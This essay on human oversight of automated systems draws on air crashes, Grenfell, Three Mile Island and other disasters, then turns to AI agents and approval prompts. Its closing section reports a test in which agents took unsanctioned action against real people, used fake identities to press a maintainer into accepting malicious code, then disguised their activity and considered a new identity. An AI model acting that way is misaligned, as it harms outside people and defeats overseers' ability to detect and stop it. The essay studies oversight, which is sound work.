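The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. When the autopilot disconnected, one of them took over and almost at once pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other correctly said that they had lost the airspeed readings. They were expected to set a suitable pitch and engine power and follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither called for it. The monitoring co-pilot noticed that they were climbing and asked the other several times to go down. The flying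 pilot lowered the nose, but not enough.

Within a minute, the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The flying pilot applied full power and kept raising the nose. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but didn't identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

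The investigators suggest that the flying pilot may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. A stall makes an airliner shake, and his training had linked shaking to excessive speed as well as to stalls. The stall warning had also sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made it seem unreliable.

The stall warning then became misleading. The aircraft's computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which silenced the warning while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the flying pilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so a correct action seemed to set off the alarm. This is an extreme case of what Hogarth calls a wicked environment, and the crew had only a few minutes to work out what was happening.

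The accident is stronger evidence against human takeover than against a human veto. The autopilot disconnected automatically because its data had become unreliable, much as supporters of automatic stopping recommend. But the fallback was manual control by two pilots who had never trained to fly the aircraft that way at high altitude. An automatic stop can detect the problem correctly and still lead to disaster if the fallback requires a skill people have lost or never had.

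The industry plans for emergencies by assuming that the crew will get the aircraft under control, diagnose the problem and then use the right procedure. A crew that loses its understanding of the situation may be unable to do any of these, which BEA describes as a "common failure mode" in this planning. Air France 447 lost its speed readings for about a minute, and the crew's early mistakes in handling the aircraft created new problems that made the original one harder to recognise.

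The courts have disagreed about who was to blame. A lower court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal found both companies guilty of manslaughter. It called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, and so did not blame the pilots. Both companies said they would appeal the new verdict.

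### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, eight months before the Air France accident, the crew of another Airbus A330 dealt successfully with a fault they did not understand. The aircraft was Qantas Flight 72, flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report on the flight in 2011.

The aircraft was at 37,000 feet when one of the three units that supply its flight data began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control. About two minutes later, the flight-control computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pushing the nose sharply down. The captain pulled back on his control stick. At first nothing seemed to happen, but then the aircraft responded and he levelled it off after it had lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later the computers pushed the nose down again, and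 this time the aircraft lost 400 feet.

Many of the people on board hit the ceiling, and at least 119 were injured. The crew could not work out what was wrong and did not know whether the aircraft would dive a third time. They diverted to Learmonth, Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. The investigators judged the crew's response timely and appropriate.

This is good evidence that people can respond well to a fault without diagnosing it. The captain could tell that the aircraft should not be diving, and he knew what level flight looked like. Landing as soon as possible was sensible for a wide range of faults, so the crew didn't need to know which one they had.

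They also had advantages over the Air France crew. It was a clear day, so they could see the horizon, and the false commands were brief. They were also seven miles up. The same dive shortly before landing might have killed everyone before the captain could respond.

Both crews also heard stall warnings and did not act on them. The Qantas crew was right to doubt the warnings, which were false, but the warning on the Air France flight was true. A general rule to trust warnings, or to distrust them after a computer fault, would have been wrong for one of the two flights. The Qantas pilots had an extra reason for doubt, because they were also getting warnings that they were flying too fast, and the instruments and the view outside showed neither problem.

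### Three crews and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crews met the same fault in the same Boeing 737 MAX on consecutive days, which allows a rare comparison. The aircraft had a system called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the angle of attack was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals.

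Indonesia's transport safety committee investigated what happened to a Lion Air 737 MAX after mechanics fitted a badly calibrated sensor. On 28 October 2018, the aircraft took off from Bali for Jakarta with a stall warning shaking the captain's control column. The captain compared the instruments, found that his were faulty and gave the controls to the first officer. MCAS, an automatic control system, then began to push the nose down. After it had done so several times, the captain used two switches to cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail.

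He turned the tail motor back on to see whether the problem had gone away. It hadn't, so he switched the motor off again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta using a hand wheel to adjust the tail. They did not know that MCAS existed, but they only had to recognise that the tail was moving when it shouldn't and remember that they could switch off its motor. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, which may have helped.

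The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain countered it each time with a switch on his control column. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. Neither pilot used the cut-off switches. They lost control of the aircraft about a minute after the handover, and all 189 people on board died.

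The captain who died noticed MCAS's nose-down movements and successfully corrected them for several minutes. But each correction dealt only with the latest movement, so MCAS could act again a few seconds later. The crew of the previous flight stopped the whole series with the cut-off switches. An overseer who can reject a machine's actions one at a time may also need a way to notice that they keep rejecting the same action and should switch the machine off.

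Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted movements of the tail and use the switches, because their training already covered a similar fault. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movements alone, without the shaking control column and other alerts that a failed sensor would also cause. As in Casner's experiment, pilots had to recognise a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form. A test that includes the machine's error but not the confusion around it will overestimate how well overseers perform.

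After the accident, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded pilots of the switches. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had a similar sensor failure shortly after leaving Addis Ababa and used the switches, but MCAS had already moved the tail a long way towards nose-down. The crew had left the engines at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the first officer could not move the tail with the hand wheel against the force of the air.

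The flight data suggest that the crew then turned the electric power back on, probably to use the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators mainly blamed MCAS. The US safety board agreed that MCAS played a central role, but argued that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, including their failure to reduce engine power.

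The Ethiopian crew had the right idea, and their veto stopped the machine, but it did not undo what the machine had already done. The Lion Air captain who used the same switches had been flying more slowly, with the tail in a better position, so the same fallback was safe for him but not for the Ethiopian crew. A veto can therefore lose value quickly with delay, even if the overseer eventually makes the right choice.

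The 737 MAX accidents are also evidence against a general policy of binding people to the machine's decision. A rule to obey the automation makes sense for collision warnings like those at Überlingen, but with MCAS it would have killed people even sooner, because these crews stayed in the air only by resisting the system.

### What accident records leave out

Official investigators document accidents at length, but successful interventions often leave little record. In a hypothetical 1,000 flights where crews try to stop a dangerous machine action, 990 might end safely and 10 in a crash. If investigators examine only the crashes, they will count 10 failures and no successes, even though crews succeeded 99% of the time. Landman and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that automation surprises pilots quite often, usually without bad consequences.

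In its investigation of the Air France 447 accident, BEA also looked at earlier flights on which crews had lost their speed readings. Like the crew of Air France 447, those crews often doubted the stall warning and didn't use the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but they landed safely. Mistakes that seem like the obvious cause of a crash can therefore go almost unnoticed on other flights. They may still be dangerous, but the accident alone can't show how often they end in a crash.

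A successful intervention can go unrecorded even when it reveals an urgent danger. After the first Lion Air flight landed in Jakarta, the captain reported problems with the speed and altitude readings. He did not mention that the control column had been shaking or that he had used switches to cut off power to the tail's motor. The mechanics worked on the problems he had reported and cleared the aircraft to fly, and the next crew took off without knowing that cutting the power had saved the previous flight.

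Simulator studies avoid this bias because researchers see every attempt, but the pilots are in no real danger. Neither simulator studies nor accident histories give a reliable rate of successful interventions in real emergencies. Accident histories are better for showing how an intervention can go wrong, and simulator studies are better for measuring how much worse the same person does when surprised.

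### Training for surprise

European and American regulators now recommend or require that airlines include surprise and startle in upset training. But surprise is hard to practise because pilots expect it when they train for it.

Varied training may help pilots respond to surprises. In an experiment that Landman describes, ten pilots practised a set of responses in mixed order, under changing conditions and with little information beforehand. Ten others practised the same responses grouped together, under constant conditions, and always knew what was coming. When both groups then faced a situation they had not practised, the pilots with varied training were more likely to apply what they had learned, and more of them landed successfully.

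The groups were small, but the result fits what Casner and colleagues found about predictable drills. It suggests that an overseer should practise with errors that vary in form and timing, mixed in with sound actions. However, the new situation still called for skills the pilots had practised. The experiment shows that varied practice helps people see that an old skill applies, but it didn't test whether people can learn to cope when none of their skills apply.

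Familiarity with the aircraft might also help. Peng, Niu and colleagues (*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, 2025) tested trainee pilots in a simulator of a single-engine aircraft they knew well and a twin-engine aircraft they knew less well. Urgent events made their flying worse in both, and more so in the less familiar aircraft. But the urgent event was a stall in one aircraft and an engine failure in the other, and different trainees flew each, so familiarity may not explain the difference. The researchers also measured performance by how far the aircraft strayed from its assigned speed, height and heading, which a stall disturbs however well the pilot responds.

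Another approach is to teach pilots a routine for the first moments after a surprise. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM developed a simple technique for the European Aviation Safety Agency and tried it on 40 KLM pilots. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* reports that pilots who used it were better at collecting information after an unexpected event. A classroom session followed by simulator coaching worked better than the classroom session alone, though pilots would need to repeat the training for it to remain effective. The pilots were volunteers, and KLM helped to design both the technique and the scale that measured their performance, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

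Landman tested a similar idea with a comparison group. Twelve pilots learned a four-step checklist: relax, call out the basic flight readings, describe the problem and make a plan. Twelve others trained without it. In four surprising scenarios, the pilots with the checklist planned ahead better and made better decisions later. But their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they tended to start the checklist before they had the aircraft under control.

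In another trial, an airline taught its pilots to respond to a shock by slowly turning their heads from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague. Hardly any of them did this in the simulator afterwards, and they had a low opinion of the method. They had received less explanation and practice than the pilots with the checklist, so the poor results may reflect the teaching more than the technique.

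A pause to think helps only if there is time for it. The Qantas crew had most of an hour between the first dive and the landing, and a checklist of this kind could have helped them decide where to go. The Air France crew had less than a minute before their aircraft left the range in which it could fly safely. Their most useful preparation would probably have been to practise a simple response until it was automatic, such as setting a known pitch and power and leaving the controls alone until the airspeed readings came back.

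## Is the alternative safer than the plan? Evidence from emergency command

A surprised pilot at least knows to aim for level flight at a sensible speed. People in charge of other emergencies often have no such state to return to. They may see that a plan is failing and still not know whether stopping it would help, because the alternatives are dangerous too and nobody has practised them.

Four disasters show how people behave in that position. The plan was a human policy at Grenfell Tower in 2017 and a foreman's order at Mann Gulch in 1949, so neither case shows how well people detect a computer's errors. But a standing policy, like an automatic system, continues until somebody stops it, and whoever stops it needs a fallback. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and on the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, people acted against what an automatic system was doing or showing.

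### Keeping a plan after it has failed

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London with a "stay put" policy. If a fire broke out in one flat, everyone else was supposed to stay at home. This is safe as long as the walls, floors and doors around each flat contain the fire until firefighters put it out, a principle engineers call compartmentation. But a refurbishment completed in 2016 had covered the outside of the tower in combustible cladding, and nobody had told the London Fire Brigade.

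The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report*, published in October 2019, reconstructs the night of 14 June 2017 almost minute by minute:

- **00.54:** A resident reports a kitchen fire on floor 4.
- **01.09:** The fire breaks out of the kitchen into the cladding.
- **01.27:** Flames reach the roof.
- **01.30:** Of the 297 people in the tower, 112 have left.
- **01.50:** The number who have left reaches 168, and the first commander hands over.
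- **02.35:** Officers in the brigade's control room decide to tell all callers to leave.
- **02.47:** A new commander at the tower, Andrew Roe, withdraws the "stay put" advice.

Seventy-two people died. The inquiry concluded that commanders should have decided between 01.30 and 01.50 to evacuate, and that doing so would probably have saved many more lives.

The first commander, Michael Dowden, could see that something was badly wrong. In less than 20 minutes he raised his request from four fire engines to 25. He said later that by 01.27 he "felt helpless". Other firefighters told the inquiry that buildings "should not behave like that". They saw that the fire was abnormal while most residents could still get out, but kept to the plan.

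The fire officer who pulled his crew out of a burning house without knowing why it was so hot had an easier choice than Dowden, because every crew knows how to leave a house. Dowden had 14 years' experience but no training in recognising when a tower needed evacuating or in how to evacuate it. The building had no evacuation plan and no general alarm. National guidance called for fire services to prepare for the failure of "stay put", but it included very little practical advice for commanders. Several more experienced or higher-ranking officers near Dowden saw the same fire and didn't suggest evacuating either. The inquiry concluded that "stay put" had become "an article of faith" in the brigade.

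The fire was unfamiliar to the commanders, but less so to others in their brigade. A cladding fire had climbed the full height of an 11-storey block on Merseyside in 1991, and another had spread up a London tower in August 2016. The brigade's fire-safety department had prepared slides about the danger, but only a small group of fire engineers received them. The head of the brigade told the inquiry that training for such a fire would be like training "for a space shuttle to land on the Shard". So what looks like a limit of human judgement was partly a failure to pass on what colleagues already knew.

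Information also failed to reach the commanders during the fire. By 01.50, about 20 callers in the tower had said they were trapped or affected by fire, heat or smoke, compared with four at Lakanal House, a London tower block where a fire killed six people in 2009. Dowden didn't know the number and didn't ask the control room. Andrew O'Loughlin, who was in command for most of the hour before Roe took over, learned only at 02.41 that as many as 58 adults and 16 children were trapped. He said this was a complete surprise.

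The officers in the control room couldn't see the tower, and their only reports from inside it were the calls, but these convinced them that no flat was safe. Roe reached the same conclusion minutes later by looking at the building, without knowing what the control room had decided. Either the calls or the sight of the building could therefore justify abandoning the plan, even to someone who didn't understand how cladding burns.

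### Whether leaving was safer

The Fire Brigades Union's *FBU Response to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 Report* (2020) disputes the inquiry's main conclusion. It accepts that the brigade's managers failed to prepare for such a fire, but rejects the criticism of the commanders. The union points out that no British fire service had carried out a mass evacuation of a burning residential tower before. Only 30 firefighters had arrived by 01.30, and only eight of them had entered the building with breathing apparatus. Many residents had already tried to leave and turned back because of smoke in the lobbies outside their flats. In the union's view, the evacuation the inquiry describes would have been a long series of rescues.

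The inquiry concedes some of this. It took no expert evidence on the question, and it doubts that there were enough firefighters at 01.30 to help everyone out. Its best evidence that people could have left is that about 80 came down the stairs in the 15 minutes before 01.30, and another 56 in the next 20 minutes. But these were the people who could leave, and those still inside included frail people, young children and residents whose lobbies had filled with smoke.

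A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Let q be the chance that the flats no longer protect the people in them, L the share of those who stay who will die if this is true, and M the share of those who leave who will die on the way out. If we ignore deaths in flats that do still protect people, leaving is safer when

q × L > M, or q > M / L

Suppose that L is 50%. If leaving kills 2% of people, a commander should tell them to go as soon as the chance that compartmentation has failed exceeds 4%. If leaving kills 15%, the chance has to exceed 30%, and if it kills 30%, the chance has to exceed 60%. (These figures are invented.)

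By this reasoning, even a small chance that compartmentation had failed was enough for a commander to order an evacuation early in the fire. Several of the commanders seem to have wanted something closer to proof. Andrew Walton, who took over from Dowden for a few minutes, said he would have considered evacuation necessary if he had known that fire was getting into the flats. Another officer, Richard Welch, had no reason to think it was, because "it's not something that we see".

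The union's evidence is mostly about M. M was probably small on the lower floors until at least 01.50, but it may have been large by 01.30 on the top floors, where smoke had already reached some lobbies. The union also quotes Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who advised the inquiry, as putting the window for a total evacuation between 00.58 and 01.40. That would have given Dowden ten minutes from 01.30, the earliest time the inquiry says he should have decided.

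M, the harm from the fallback, also rose while commanders tried to establish whether they needed it. The stairs were mostly clear of smoke until about 01.50, but by 02.20 the smoke in them was a risk to life. Taking longer to become certain therefore raised the degree of certainty commanders needed, whereas more time to decide usually helps an overseer.

The inquiry and the union are partly arguing about different actions. An organised evacuation takes crews, equipment and a plan, while withdrawing the advice takes much less. Call handlers can just stop telling people to stay. Withdrawing the advice is closer to a bare veto, and Dowden could have asked the control room to do it by 01.50. Residents would then have had to judge the smoke outside their doors, which some of them could do better than anyone on the ground.

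### What changed when the advice changed

Even a bare veto has to reach the people who are following the plan. During the Grenfell Tower fire, a police operator told a caller on floor 10 at 01.28 to get everybody out. The people in that flat didn't leave, and 13 minutes later one of them said they couldn't because it was pitch-black outside the door. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Inquiry day 42* reports that after the fire brigade changed its stay-put advice, residents heard about the change only if they rang back. By custom, operators didn't call people back, though their system had stored the numbers. The Gazette's *Grenfell Tower resident told stay put advice changed inquiry hears* reports that more than 15 minutes after the change, one resident was still told to stay.

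After Roe took over, 36 people escaped, eight of them from floors 21 and 22. Their escapes can't be attributed to the new advice alone. Roe also sent in as many firefighters with long-lasting breathing apparatus as he could to help people down, without firefighting equipment and against the brigade's policy, and some residents might have left anyway. According to STV News' *'Stay put' advice at Grenfell 'may have cost lives'*, the inquiry's lead lawyer said at the start of the hearings that withdrawing the advice at 02.47 might have been a mere formality or might have come too late for people it could have saved. Still, the escapes show that the stairs were passable for some people more than an hour after the inquiry's deadline, in much worse conditions than Dowden faced.

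### Stopping a response that was working

The harm at Grenfell came from failing to stop a plan, whereas at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, it came from stopping a safety system that was working correctly.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system stuck open, and cooling water escaped. Emergency pumps started automatically and forced in more. The operators watched the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the system. In normal operation, a high level means the system has plenty of water. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, or "go solid", because they would then lose control of the pressure. But the open valve was at the top of the tank, so the level there rose while the reactor was running short of water.

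The operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that this left much of the reactor's core uncovered for long periods and severely damaged it. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, states that about 32,000 gallons leaked in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The pumps were supplying about three times that much before the operators intervened and less than a third of it afterwards.

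This was a false veto with a very bad fallback. The operators could have turned the pumps back up at any moment, so cutting them must have seemed cautious. But a reversible action may still cause permanent harm, as it did to the core. The operators also had far more time than a pilot. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and at any point they could have closed a backup valve and ended the leak. The President's Commission found that the plant's managers and engineers also had difficulty working out what was happening.

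The case supports the view that people should sometimes have to follow the machine. The emergency was unfamiliar to the people, but engineers had designed the pumps to handle it by replacing lost cooling water. A rule against reducing the flow until several independent readings agreed would probably have saved the reactor.

However, Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a blog post that defends the operators, argues that they were following their training, which told them to cut the flow when they saw the level in the tank rise. If that is right, they overrode a good automatic rule more because a bad written rule told them to than because they were using their own judgement. Requiring operators to follow instructions more strictly would have helped only if somebody had first noticed that these instructions were wrong for a small leak. According to the commission,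 the nuclear regulator had concentrated on large leaks.

### Rejecting what was right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had been fighting Iranian speedboats, and its crew believed an F-14 fighter was diving to attack. The ship carried Aegis, then among the most advanced radar and air-defence systems in the world. Its radar showed the aircraft climbing, and the aircraft was sending the correct identification code for an airliner, according to the Navy history reproduced in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*.

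The captain asked for an update on the aircraft by its computer-generated number, 4474, and was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the computer had given the airliner another number, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet far away over the Gulf of Oman, so the report described the jet.

Early accounts blamed the crew. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data. *The Vincennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, explores how far the swapped numbers could account for the mistake. The two explanations are compatible. The crew expected an attack, so when one report fitted that expectation, they had little reason to check whether it was about the right aircraft. The machine had the correct information, but its way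 of labelling aircraft made it easy to look up the wrong one.

The crew started an action instead of stopping one, so this was not a veto, but it is still relevant because they set aside correct data from a machine in favour of their own mistaken account of the situation. The case also contains a less obvious failed veto. The captain of a nearby ship, the USS *Sides*, saw the aircraft climbing gradually, found no sign of a fighter's electronics and independently reached the correct conclusion that it was an airliner. He had a radio but kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had a better picture. He was deferring to a machine whose own crew had misunderstood it.

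In the Mann Gulch fire, a person found the correct answer. On 5 August 1949 a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed near a forest fire in Montana. The fire turned towards them, and they fled up a steep, grassy slope. With the flames close behind, their foreman, Wag Dodge, lit a second fire in the grass ahead. Once it had burned off the fuel, he lay down in the ashes and called to the others to join him, but nobody did. Thirteen men died. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others outran the fire.

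In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) asks why the crew ignored Dodge, their foreman. He sees them as a tiny organisation held together by the roles of leader, second in command and crew member. They had expected what firefighters called a "10:00 fire", one they could control by ten the next morning. When the fire stopped making sense and Dodge told them to throw away their tools, Weick argues, those roles broke down and the foreman's orders lost their authority. Norman Maclean's *Young Men and Fire*, on which Weick relied, gives some reason to doubt part of this. In Maclean's account, the men had given up hope of an easy fire well before the end, because Dodge had already called the gulch a death trap.

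Whatever their reason for refusing, the crew were like an overseer who receives a sound proposal that seems insane. Lighting a fire in front of people who are running from one looks like a fatal mistake. The men had seconds to decide, and Dodge had no time to explain. Their refusal was a false veto, the kind that worries people who want to require overseers to defer to the machine. But the men couldn't have known that the order was a good one, and a crew that followed every strange order from a frightened leader would also lose people.

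Weick proposes preparing people to take over one another's roles. In the part of the article reprinted by the USDA Forest Service, he suggests that each member should be able to mentally take on every role in the crew, so that if the organisation collapses, he can still see what the foreman is trying to do. The equivalent for an overseer would be knowing in advance what kinds of unusual action a machine might take, and why. That helps only with actions somebody has already thought of, and Dodge seems to have come up with his on the spot.

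### Cost, time and feedback

The four cases differ in what the alternative cost, how long people had, and what they could learn while they decided.

| | What people did | Cost of the alternative | Time to decide | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grenfell Tower** | Kept the plan | For leaving: low at first on the lower floors, disputed higher up, and rising | 20 minutes or more | Plentiful, but most of it never reached the commanders |
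| **Three Mile Island** | Cut back a sound automatic response | For cutting the flow: loss of the core | More than two hours | Misleading, because the level rose as the reactor lost water |
| **USS *Vincennes*** | Acted against correct data | For holding fire: none in fact, but possibly the ship if the attack had been real | A few minutes | Correct on the radar, but a true report about another aircraft contradicted it |
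| **Mann Gulch** | Refused a sound order | For running: death for most of the crew | Seconds | None until it was too late |

Feedback seems to have mattered more than time. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and used them badly, because the reading they trusted most indicated the opposite of what was happening. The control room officers at Grenfell had a steady stream of calls from people who could see smoke coming under their doors, and they reached the right decision without seeing the tower. They reached it late, but their most senior officer had arrived only 20 minutes earlier.

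No general preference for stopping or for carrying on would have worked in all four cases. "If in doubt, stop" would have been good advice on the *Vincennes*, but it is roughly what the operators did at Three Mile Island. At Grenfell its meaning is unclear, because the plan was itself to do nothing. An automatic system that froze in unfamiliar situations would have kept residents in their flats, which was the policy that failed. The case for automatic stopping therefore depends on somebody having checked that the state the system stops in is still safe, and the unfamiliar situation may itself have made that state unsafe.

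Like the air accidents, these are famous disasters, so they say little about how often people choose badly.

### Preparing the alternative in advance

Research on ordinary incidents suggests one reason a standing plan can go unquestioned. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) fitted British incident commanders with helmet cameras at 33 real incidents in six fire services, then played back the footage and asked them to explain their decisions. Official guidance assumed that commanders assess the situation, form a plan and carry it out. In practice, the commanders most often went straight from assessment to action, and they gave little sign of thinking ahead about the consequences.

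This fits the earlier fireground study, in which commanders recognised a situation and acted on the first option that came to mind. This approach is fast and usually works, but a commander who never puts a plan into words has no obvious moment to compare it with an alternative. At Grenfell, for example, command passed from Dowden to Walton to O'Loughlin within about ten minutes, and the officers did not discuss evacuation at either handover.

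In a follow-up published the same year, Cohen-Hatton and Honey tried to create that moment through training. They taught some commanders to ask, before acting, what goal the action served, what they expected to happen and whether the benefit justified the risk. Others had standard training. In three experiments, set in a virtual environment, on a training ground and at a live fire, commanders taught the questions were more likely to form explicit plans and to think ahead. Those with standard training mostly went straight from gathering information to acting, as commanders had at real incidents.

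The test incidents included a house fire, a road crash and a burning skip, all of which commanders know well. The questions might also help in a situation like Grenfell, but the experiments don't show whether they do. O'Loughlin would have found it harder to go without the control room's information if he had asked himself what he expected to happen to residents who stayed where they were. But the third question, whether the benefit justifies the risk, requires an alternative to compare the plan with, and Dowden had no workable one in mind.

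British authorities have since concentrated on making evacuation a workable fallback. Fire services have completed policies and training for partial and total evacuation of tower blocks, according to the UK government's *Progress against the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 recommendations February 2025* (2025). Official guidance for new blocks over 18 metres now includes systems that let firefighters send an evacuation signal to all or part of the building. The government decided against requiring them in existing blocks because it had only limited evidence that they work. These measures make evacuation less risky and leave the commander's judgement as it was, which may be more dependable than trying to improve that judgement. A commander who can clear a tower quickly and fairly safely doesn't need to be nearly as sure that the plan has failed before ordering an evacuation.

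Incident commanders have begun to use AI, so far mostly for predictions. KXAN's *Central Texas fire departments adopt AI modeling tool* reports that several fire departments around Austin use a program's forecasts of wildfire spread to decide where to place crews and whether to call in more staff. The USDA Forest Service's *Leveraging AI support wildfire response research and innovation* (2026) describes work with Microsoft, Google and others on tools for use before, during and after wildfires. FIRE ADAPT, a project covered in BriefGlance's *Fighting Fire with Code*, goes further by mapping the decisions a wildfire commander must make, the best time to make each one and the information each requires.

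A commander can ignore advice from any of these tools, so the question of a veto hardly arises yet. But a map of decisions can include only the decisions its makers thought of. A map based on London practice before 2017 would probably have had no entry for evacuating a tower block, and a commander who relied on it would have had one more reason not to consider it. A much simpler program might have done more good at Grenfell just by counting the trapped callers on each floor and showing the total to whoever was in command. O'Loughlin could then have known by about 02.00 most of what he learned at 02.41.

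## Does this evidence apply to AI agents?

Pilots know how to fly and fire commanders have fought many fires, but someone who supervises an AI agent may never have done the agent's job. Agents also differ from earlier machines in the consequences of a refusal, how often they ask for approval, and who describes the situation to the overseer. Some of these differences make a veto more useful than in a cockpit, and others make it less useful.

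### Work beyond the overseer's competence

In *Aligned to whom?*, Lopopolo (2026) warns people who build agents that they can't evaluate risks in fields they don't know. Lopopolo, an expert software engineer, has never been happy with the code that models write by default, and is therefore less willing to trust them in accounting, finance or law, where a programmer wouldn't notice similar faults. Many users probably trust models more in unfamiliar fields, because the work looks fine to them when they can't see its faults.

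Expertise in a neighbouring field may not help much. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi cite research showing that experts rely too heavily on AI when working just outside their own specialism. One example is an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

On some tasks, agents already outperform specialists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on safety benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Giving the agents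 the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't improve the results.

People can't oversee such an agent by having better ideas than it does. But in this experiment benchmarks showed whether a method worked, so nobody had to judge the idea behind it. A veto can still work when the agent is far more skilled than the overseer, if the overseer can check the result, much as the Qantas captain could see that the aircraft was diving without knowing why. Chen and his co-authors cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where results can't be tested this way, because flawed human judgement lets their errors pass.

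The pilots in the stall studies were surprised for a few seconds, but a person who approves an agent's tax calculations without knowing tax law is dealing with unfamiliar material all day, and may judge individual actions very poorly. The veto may also add less safety because a very capable agent makes few harmful mistakes for an overseer to prevent.

### Refusing an action and halting an operation

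A user usually loses little by refusing a single agent action, whereas a pilot who disconnects the autopilot has to fly the aircraft. If the user won't let the agent delete a folder, the folder is still there and the agent can suggest something else. Even an overseer with poor judgement can add safety when there is so little to lose by refusing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, saw a refusal of this kind work in July 2026. It was testing agents on a difficult cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer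 to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

The human veto worked here, under favourable conditions. The code could not enter the project without approval, so refusing it left the project unchanged. Maintainers also know their own projects and have long dealt with suspicious code from strangers, although an AI agent posing as several strangers is new. AISI writes that some of the agents' attempts came close to succeeding, and that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" stopped them. A more capable agent might have got past the same people. One refusal is also not enough to estimate how often maintainers would catch such code, and AISI cautions that it observed only a few events under very specific conditions.

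The people running the test took longer to notice. The agents' unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. On 28 July, its general security monitoring automatically flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then worked out what was happening, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

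Refusing the code did not stop the agent. After someone challenged its contribution in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. The Lion Air captain had the same problem when he countered each nose-down movement but left MCAS running. Halting the runs stopped the agents but didn't undo what they had done. AISI had to work with GitHub, the platform the agents had used, to remove what they had left there. One agent had posted instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents in the test found and followed.

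AISI could halt all the test runs with little disruption because nobody depended on them. If a company halts an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database, both the old and new copies may be incomplete. The best time to veto such an operation is before the first step that is hard to reverse, but at that point the overseer has seen very little of what the agent will do.

### Hundreds of requests

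Most airline pilots rarely if ever have to recover from a real upset, but someone using an AI agent may answer dozens of approval requests in an afternoon. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turned the requests off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

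Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so these high approval rates don't prove that users are careless. If 1 command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of them.

A more informative test used dangerous commands. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the software company Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline during the session.

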